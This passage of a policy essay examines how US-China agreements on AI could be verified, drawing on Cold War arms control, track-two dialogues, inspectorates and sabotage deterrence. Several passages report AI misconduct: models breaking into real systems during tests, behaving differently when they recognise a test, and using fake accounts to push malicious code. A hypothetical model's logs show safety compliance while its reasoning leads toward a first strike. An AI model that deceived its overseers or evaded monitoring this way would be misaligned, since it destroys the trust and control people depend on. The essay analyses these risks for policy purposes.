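Inspectors could still count missiles if armed forces used such models, so Fujimoto and Benz go too far in concluding that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement. Their conclusion is much stronger for an agreement meant to stop an AI from starting a war, because no test can yet verify what a model will decide in a crisis. Records of the model's work may not help either. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system whose logs show every safety procedure being followed while the model's actual reasoning leads towards a first strike.

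Doubt about an AI can also increase doubt about the government that uses it. If an autonomous weapon attacks by mistake, the other side has to decide whether somebody ordered the attack. Governments normally clear up such incidents by explaining what happened and offering evidence. A government that cannot explain its own system's behaviour, or promise that the mistake will not happen again, has little to offer. A government could also blame the AI for an attack it had ordered.

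Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals may therefore want each other's weapons to stay under human control, even if neither trusts the humans involved. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm instead of following procedure, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. But a rule requiring human control would be hard to verify, because an inspector could confirm that an officer must approve a launch but not that the officer would ever overrule the machine.

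### What developers can vouch for

Governments have not always known the facts about their own weapons. Leitenberg records that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Somebody in Moscow still knew the facts, whereas it is possible that nobody knows the equivalent facts about an AI system.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran into a mild form of this problem in 2026. It searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed in July that its models had broken into real outside systems during three of the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent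 cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider search of some 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic's first disclosure was correct but incomplete, a problem a nuclear inspector would recognise. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, so an inspector who checked only for dishonesty would have missed an incident.

Predicting what a model will do is harder than finding out what it has done. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on a series of probability judgments. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It reaches this conclusion by combining weaker ones, including that its training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such a fault. As with the six layers of treaty verification, combining evidence helps less if one flaw can affect several pieces.

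One such flaw may be that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists as a limit of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than it believes. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test was the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

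METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

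The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. More access might not have settled the question. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered a different subject, how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A treaty inspector in that position could report a conclusion but could not show a sceptical government the evidence behind it.

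METR's reason for judging the risk low helps explain why many AI safety researchers want to limit computing power. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, and a limit on training compute may keep models that weak without anyone having to determine their aims. Without a limit, METR's reason holds only until somebody trains a more capable model.

AI researchers differ in how much they distrust today's systems. The Anthropic researcher evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" and worries mainly about future ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seek a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have mostly treated this year's incidents as a crisis of alignment. Inspectors can check network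 connections and access rights much more easily than a model's aims, so an agreement could cover failures of containment sooner than failures of alignment.

### Proof before trust

Chinese scholars are suspicious of American motives too. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" describe real risks but have also become tools of American industrial policy, helping US companies and justifying export controls. From Beijing, an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models looks inseparable from those companies' interests. This mirrors Dodge and Hochberg's belief that China promotes AI rules to slow the United States down.

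Dong proposes building checks without waiting for trust, as Cold War rivals did. Independent testers would examine a model before release for its most worrying abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders confirm these facts without seeing the model's weights.

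Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, Dong treats a rival's bad faith as a reason to build verification. Dong also takes doubts about the AI itself seriously, warning that models are opaque, change quickly and may recognise a test. A single certificate would therefore give little assurance, and checks would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

Most of these tools are better suited to checking a rival state than an AI. A tamper-evident record can expose a company that lies about which model it ran, but it covers only what the model has already done. Mathematical proof, which Dong also recommends, can sometimes show that code written by a model matches the model's description of it, but not what the model will write next. Dong expects rivals to keep arguing about where to draw red lines and whose test data to use, and those arguments would be harder to settle for a model's aims than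 for its actions.

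## Whether dialogue and small steps must come before binding limits

Governments that cannot agree on what counts as a safe model are unlikely to sign a treaty on model safety soon. Many former negotiators would therefore begin with confidence-building measures, including hotlines, notifications, incident reports and shared technical terms. These require little of governments and give officials practice in dealing with each other before anything important depends on it. Many AI safety researchers would take the same steps but think AI is advancing too fast to wait for the results. They want to build verification now, so that governments can accept limits without first learning to trust each other.

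MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, set out a cautious version of the gradual view for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. American and Chinese specialists would meet regularly to compare how they test models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with making weapons. Neither side would offer concessions, and each would adopt safeguards voluntarily, whatever the other did. Red lines might follow once the meetings had restored some trust. But MacCarthy and Schonander advise against aiming for a treaty or even shared norms, so it is unclear whether they intend the process to lead to limits at all.

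Chris McGuire, who served under President Biden, thinks the talks should aim for agreements that place some constraints on both countries' AI, but MacCarthy and Schonander disagree.

Chinese specialists mostly favour small steps too, judging by the views collected in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests joint exercises, agreed terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to report safety incidents, but says China would not accept compliance rules that the United States had written alone.

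### Thirteen experts and twelve topics

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, polled people on both sides of this divide for an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six came from AI safety and track-two dialogues. Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible topics for government talks on AI, scoring each from 1 to 5 for feasibility and again for value in reducing serious risks.

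Both groups considered co-operation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw them as more urgent. Four topics came out on top when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
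- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

The former officials gave the first three of these no better than even odds. Kimmel would still start with those three, because the two governments' interests mostly coincide and specialists can discuss the threats in technical terms.

Thirteen people, found through Kimmel's own contacts and some referrals, are enough to illustrate a disagreement but not to show how common it is. People who take part in unofficial talks probably believe in them, while the former officials remember the talks that failed. The poll asked about topics for dialogue, so it does not show what either group thinks of a treaty.

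The officials have seen many earlier efforts fail. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for such crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 the two governments promised not to hack each other for trade secrets with the intent of helping their companies. Kimmel describes that promise as short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

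Kimmel contrasts this record with "Plan A", a scenario in which a deal with China contains the risks of frontier AI. The scenario draws on arms control and includes agreements on declaring computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. Kimmel calls such scenarios "wide-eyed". Beijing may see the deal as a covert way to hold China back, and is reluctant to offer the openness and restraint that arms control requires. Kimmel finds a better nuclear parallel in China's present behaviour, since it seems to be racing for parity with the United States instead of negotiating while it is behind.

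That is a serious objection to a pause by 2029, but a weaker one to any pause at all, because a government that refuses to negotiate while it is behind may become more willing as it catches up. The terms also matter. A ceiling on training runs would stop the leading country first, whereas a freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American lead. Beijing could therefore welcome some limits because they would slow the United States, as Dodge and Hochberg expect, and resist others as containment, as Kimmel expects.

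Kimmel also reports that American hawks criticize dialogue, saying that long negotiations suit a government that is happy with things as they are. Both governments may want to look responsible while putting off anything binding. AI safety researchers also worry about long negotiations, but because developers keep training larger models in the meantime.

### Verification without trust

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists that began in England in 2023, produced one of the clearest statements of the other view. Gardels writes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. At the second meeting, in Beijing in 2024, the group proposed red lines against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek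 power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

At the third meeting, in Venice later that year, the scientists discussed how governments could enforce such red lines. They proposed an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and a requirement that developers show their systems will not cross the lines. They also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research, growing eventually to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. The research would develop ways for states to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs, without exposing private data. The scientists argued that verification that all sides trusted had let states make specific agreements during earlier periods of tension and could do so again.

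The group's first steps are much like the diplomats': registering models, disclosing information and reporting incidents. MIRI's staged plan for a halt starts similarly. So hardly anyone wants to skip the small steps. The dispute is over whether governments should fund and test verification during the talks or wait until the talks have improved relations.

### What the unofficial talks produced

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference. Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, because the US and Chinese governments do not trust each other on these issues. Its members can try out ideas that officials have no time to develop, and both governments can deny any connection with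 the results. Hass describes progress as "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then sudden advances follow. They mention no joint text, which makes the dialogue's influence hard to assess.

Another series of talks is better documented. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a meeting in May 2024 and the work that led up to it. By about 2020 the participants were drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, recalls that the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote down their definitions. For instance, the Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system".

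The group also acted out a scenario in which an autonomous weapon kills another country's pilot by mistake. The participants realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done much work on safety standards and openness, so they drafted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. Much work remained. When they discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent, possibly as a joke, and the Americans were appalled.

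One participant in the track-two talks thinks that without them, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. This is plausible, but the participant is anonymous and has an interest in the dialogue's reputation.

### Geneva and the statement on nuclear weapons

The 2023 summit led to the first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail and the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation,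 which left the two sides expecting different agendas. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for more than two years.

In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with this result. MacCarthy and Schonander do not treat the statement as a formal agreement, because neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. They say the negotiators settled only when and how to announce a policy each side already wanted.

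The statement shows that two rivals can say something useful about AI after a bad meeting. It is poor evidence that dialogue leads to limits, since it required neither side to give anything up and included no way to check compliance. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants to build on the statement by adding detailed rules for assessing risk and bringing in Britain, France and Russia.

### The dialogue announced in May 2026

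Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. They took about four months to begin. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade talks. The setting was awkward because MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both governments to keep AI risk separate from export controls, and trade disputes had already contributed to the failure of the Geneva meeting.

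When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". So at least part of the US government does not intend these small steps to lead to binding limits.

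Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the talks should cover next, still described the round as due that month. By early December, there was no clear report that it had taken place.

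Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control, and does not mention a military agreement. Without a joint text, the two governments could later disagree about what they promised. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

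### Whether small steps have led to limits

The Cold War offers examples for both sides of the argument:

| Small step | What followed | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, June 1963 | Partial ban on nuclear tests, August 1963 | Little, because both were responses to the Cuban missile crisis |
| US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | First SALT agreements, May 1972 | Talks on limits can produce small steps, since this one came out of the SALT negotiations |
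| Notice of large military exercises in Europe, 1975, with compulsory inspections added in 1986 | INF Treaty, 1987, and limits on conventional forces in Europe, 1990 | The best case for the gradual view, though it took more than a decade |
| Voluntary reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1986 | No inspectors, after the verification protocol failed in 2001 | Small steps can outlast the hope of anything stronger |
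| India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites, 1988 | Nuclear tests by both in 1998 and growing arsenals | Small steps can survive for decades without leading to limits |
| US-China defence telephone line, 2008 | No limits, and an unanswered call in 2023 | A channel is useful only if both sides choose to use it |

These cases are prominent rather than representative, and even the best one has another possible explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, which could account for both the inspections of 1986 and the treaties that followed. The inspections probably still helped, because Moscow had long treated foreign inspectors on its territory as spies, and the 1986 agreement gave it some experience of admitting them before it signed the INF Treaty.

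Some small steps were useful even though they did not lead to limits. India and Pakistan still exchange lists of their nuclear sites every year, which is useful to two governments that have come close to war several times. The biological reports are more troubling, because the Soviet Union took part in the exchange while hiding its weapons programme. Nobody checked the reports, so taking part made the Soviet Union look open.

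In the European case, unlike with the telephone line, governments gradually added duties that others could check. An incident channel for AI could develop in the same way if the two sides agreed on what they had to report and later allowed some way to confirm it, but a telephone number alone would not better prepare them to verify a limit.

### Two decades of practice with seismographs

The Group of Scientific Experts is the strongest precedent for doing technical work before a treaty. The Geneva disarmament conference set it up in 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, to work out how countries could pool earthquake data to detect nuclear tests. Governments appointed the members, who included American and Soviet scientists, so it was more official than a track-two dialogue. But the group did not negotiate a ban, and its mandate left the most political question, whether a monitoring system would be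 adequate to verify a ban, to the diplomats.

The group ran three large trials. In the first, held in 1984, dozens of countries exchanged measurements from their seismic records. The second, in 1991, made much more use of the recorded waves themselves. The third began in 1995 as a prototype of a permanent worldwide system. Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had started in January 1994, and the treaty was ready to sign in September 1996. Diplomats could hardly have finished in under three years if they had also needed to invent the monitoring network.

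Supporters of small steps can point out that patient technical co-operation made a complicated treaty possible. AI safety researchers can answer that this co-operation did not depend on good relations, since the scientists kept working through the early 1980s, when the superpowers had little trust in each other. That suggests American and Chinese engineers could test ways of monitoring data centres now.

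This history should worry both sides. The nuclear powers carried out hundreds of tests while the experts worked, and having a design ready did not make governments want a ban. The end of the Cold War probably did more to change their minds. The treaty has still not entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

Seismologists also worked on a problem that did not change. An explosion of a given size in a given kind of rock sent out the same waves in 1996 as in 1976, so each trial built on the last. AI hardware and training methods change within a year or two, and a monitor that works on today's chips may fail on the next generation. The official US-China talks on AI lapsed for 28 months after Geneva, during which the computing power used in frontier training runs rose more than fortyfold if it kept growing fivefold a year. Daley proposes short rounds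 of joint testing to keep the method of the Group of Scientific Experts but shorten its timetable, though Daley cannot know whether governments would move any faster once the tests had succeeded.

### Weapons experts and AI companies at Asilomar

Another way to save time is to bring in companies before governments agree on anything. On 8 and 9 April 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities, think tanks and US national laboratories met in Pacific Grove, California. The organisers, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, named their "Asilomar process" after the biologists' conference of 1975. Shaw and colleagues explain that the aim is "anticipatory arms control", which means restraint before a technology becomes militarised or too widespread to limit.

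After the meeting its secretariat released seven principles for AI in nuclear and biological security:

1. AI must protect human survival.
2. People must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. The governance of AI must strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability.
4. AI developers must help to anticipate and govern risks.
5. Those who use AI for monitoring and verification must do so responsibly and ethically.
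6. Governance must include countries from around the world.
7. AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

Shaw and colleagues criticise two views of AI risk. "Doomerism" treats AI as a possible cause of human extinction or loss of control, while the other view focuses only on whether AI could help terrorists or weak states build a bomb or start a pandemic. They call the second concern legitimate, especially in biology, but think most of the nuclear and biological risk lies between the two. For example, AI might help a technically advanced country overcome the last obstacles to a nuclear weapon, or persuade leaders in a crisis that they have a brief chance to strike first.

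This middle ground gives arms control experts and AI companies plenty to work on together. It does not resolve the disagreement with MIRI's researchers, who could accept every one of these dangers and still consider extinction the larger one. The principles are also very general. The second repeats what Biden and Xi had already affirmed, and none sets a limit that an inspector could check.

Shaw and colleagues see the process as a complement to existing treaties, which are moving slowly. Negotiators at the NPT review conference in May removed every mention of AI from the draft text. Several states and leading AI companies have endorsed the need for a continuing process, but Shaw and colleagues admit that it must now reach people who are not already convinced. They plan a second conference for April 2027, with the UN's disarmament research institute and a laboratory at Berkeley.

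### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take small steps with a larger group of countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in what AI systems do.

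Incident reporting and a statement of principle are typical confidence-building measures, and Trump and Xi have both endorsed human control in some form. Independent checks would go further, because outsiders would examine systems that developers now mostly test themselves. These checks would also show how little anyone can yet promise about safety. Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government could therefore sign the compact in good faith and be unable to show that it was complying.

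The compact starts in a difficult political position. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios's warning about global governance seems to apply to independent checks. Burnham might win American support by dropping those checks, but the compact would then add little to what the United States and China have already said to each other.

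## Who inspects, and what happens after a violation

Someone would have to carry out the independent checks that Britain wants in its Manchester Compact. Arms control offers three kinds of inspector. The parties can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. They can create a new inspectorate, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which was set up under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Or they can give the job to an existing organisation, as the parties to the NPT did with the IAEA.

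In April 2026 the disarmament centre in Uppsala where Hatz works opened its database of arms control agreements to about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students for a two-day online sprint on AI governance. Two teams studied who carries out inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari wrote *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, and Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues wrote *Who Watches?* Both teams used the same 99 verification mechanisms. A mechanism is a single arrangement for checking compliance, and one treaty can have several.

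| Type of agreement | Parties inspect each other | An institution inspects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) | 38 |
| All | 78 (79%) | 21 (21%) | 99 |

In ten of the 18 multilateral cases the agreement had created the institution, and in the other eight it used an existing one.

The sprint's publications give figures that seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things. The full database contains 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. The 99 mechanisms date from 1959 to 2015 and come from about a quarter of those agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties in that quarter, while Chennery and colleagues count 31. Neither team explains the difference, but it does not affect the percentages, which count mechanisms. The word "independent" is more misleading. Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) describes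 the highest level of oversight in the full database as checks by an independent body, but in 78 of the 99 mechanisms the inspectors came from the parties themselves.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty institutional inspectors. The table shows a weaker precedent, since the parties did the inspecting in slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms too. The practical case for institutional inspectors is stronger. If each of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members inspected all the others, there would be 37,056 pairings of inspector and inspected. A government can also dismiss a rival's findings as political more easily than it can dismiss a neutral staff's.

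But bilateral inspections have usually been tougher. In *Trust but Quantify*, also from the sprint, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored highest with 59, followed by New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). The team attributes these high scores to political symmetry, because each superpower could demand the same rigour from the other. But the 2015 Iran nuclear deal came fourth with 49, even though its inspectors checked only Iran. The scores also depend on weights the team chose, and the Biological Weapons Convention gets 19 despite having no inspectors.

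### An inspectorate for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would create a new organisation instead of adding AI to the IAEA's duties. It would involve industry, as the OPCW does, and borrow its technical design from the CTBTO, whose monitoring system has 337 facilities. The design has three parts:

- A global network would continuously collect power-grid data, records of chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud services, and readings that companies volunteer.
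- Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or a member's request, and would visit the largest sites routinely.
- Some anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation.

The emphasis on continuous monitoring comes from the data, in which institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate that parties inspecting each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want the treaty to protect national technical means from interference. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both set a precedent for this, although the researchers call it novel for a multilateral treaty because all ten such clauses in their data are bilateral.

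They give three reasons why the comparison between AI and older weapons is weak. The first is dual use. Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation, whereas an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This argument understates the difficulty of chemical inspection, because many ingredients of nerve agents have civilian uses.

Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced inspectors because of its seven-year limit on service. An AI inspectorate could count chips without hiring frontier engineers, but it would need some of them to examine models. Those engineers might hope to work next for the companies they were inspecting.

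The last problem is that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep rewriting its procedures. By contrast, chemical weapons inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed.

Chennery and colleagues looked at the same data but would start by having governments oversee AI laboratories while diplomats lay the groundwork for an international body. That would be quicker, and a treaty would need national law to reach private companies anyway. But the data cover states inspecting other states. A government that inspects its own companies does not reassure a rival unless the rival can check the inspectors' work.

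### Iran, Syria and Russia

The IAEA and the OPCW have little power to punish a state. Their inspectors collect and judge evidence. The OPCW can suspend a member's rights, but for tougher penalties both organisations depend on individual governments and the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines what followed in three cases.

After Iranians exposed their country's secret nuclear work in the early 2000s, the IAEA investigated and found violations, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations and then to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Wasil concludes that even a well-inspected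 agreement depends on governments continuing to want it.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran then suspended co-operation, and the agency could no longer verify a stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, roughly ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear plants but also left inspectors knowing much less about the nuclear programme.

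A permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to block both the investigation and the punishment of an ally, as Russia did for Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia, which had pledged to support Syria, used its veto to end the work of a joint UN-OPCW team that identified those responsible for attacks. In 2021 the other members of the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

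Russia itself faced less scrutiny. The US government concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and imposed sanctions. Wasil found no official OPCW investigation of the allegations. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a 2023 vote but remained a member of the organization.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage draws a similar lesson from the bombing of Iran. An AI agency, Brundage says, would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about facts. The IAEA largely had the nuclear equivalent of both, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but Iran was bombed anyway. Brundage still wants an AI agency, and thinks chips are easier to track than nuclear technology. Such an agency could give competitors confidence that everyone was meeting basic safety standards, but it could not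 tell governments what to do about anyone who refused.

Even good inspectors may leave what Brundage calls a "last mile" of uncertainty. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspection agency could probably monitor the ten largest data centres, but monitoring the top 100 would be much harder. It might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its research. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks some critical changes in AI might take only hours or even seconds, though nobody knows yet. AI auditors might help inspectors keep up, if governments could trust the auditors.

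### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the rules favour the accuser. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection.

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. That helps explain why no state requested one in Syria, since an accuser could expect the Security Council to block any punishment. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because suspects without such backing have not faced a challenge either. An accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the violation. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because they arrived too late, the suspect can claim innocence and might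 demand an inspection in return. Governments also have quieter options, such as asking for clarification or inviting OPCW experts to analyse samples, as Ukraine did.

In the sprint's data, Chennery and colleagues found that institutions ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenges but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. The researchers infer that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. But the dataset records powers written into agreements, not inspections that took place, so it makes challenge inspections seem to work better than they do.

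Automatic triggers would remove the need for an accuser, but they would move the argument to the people who set the trigger. A more sensitive trigger would miss fewer violations but cause more false alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the question of how sensitive to make it for later work. A trigger also needs data, so a hidden site might never set one off.

US-Russian treaties avoided accusations more simply, by giving each side a quota of inspections. Under New START, each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. A quota would suit an AI agreement between two countries, and an agency could run a similar system by choosing sites at random. Neither method can force a government to admit inspectors, as Russia showed when it refused to resume inspections in 2022.

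The Iran deal went further by making part of the punishment nearly automatic. If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally of Iran could protect it with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The sanctions had less effect because Russia and China refused to recognise them.

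### Whether monitoring concentrates power

An inspectorate gives power to whoever decides what it looks for. A team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South tested this idea on the same 128 agreements. One member coded each agreement for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the work of reporting and complying) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged. Multilateral agreements offered more consultation than bilateral ones but weaker inspections. The team fears that an AI agency would give most countries a seat and a complaints procedure, while the few that own the computing power would decide what counts as a violation.

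The coding alone cannot establish this. Access and burden would rise together in almost any system, because admitting inspectors is a burden. The data also show whether a mechanism exists but not who must submit to it. The NPT looks mild by this measure, though it requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons and leaves the arsenals of five nuclear-armed states largely unexamined. The team therefore also asked whether states consented to the system and whether they could leave without ruinous losses, which it could answer only by reading the history.

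The historical evidence is the stronger part of the argument. India rejected the NPT as discriminatory, built nuclear weapons and gained international standing. A lopsided AI agreement could similarly tempt governments to leave, although leaving would not protect them from a misaligned system built elsewhere. The objection applies directly to MIRI's draft treaty, which would give the United States and China all verification data. Even a fairer inspectorate would depend on powerful states to act on its findings.

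### Threatening sabotage

If inspectors cannot enforce an agreement, rivals might restrain each other by threatening to wreck dangerous projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. Their reasoning goes as follows:

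1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully.
3. They could stop the project. Frontier training needs huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is weak, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.
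4. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying to get ahead of everyone else.

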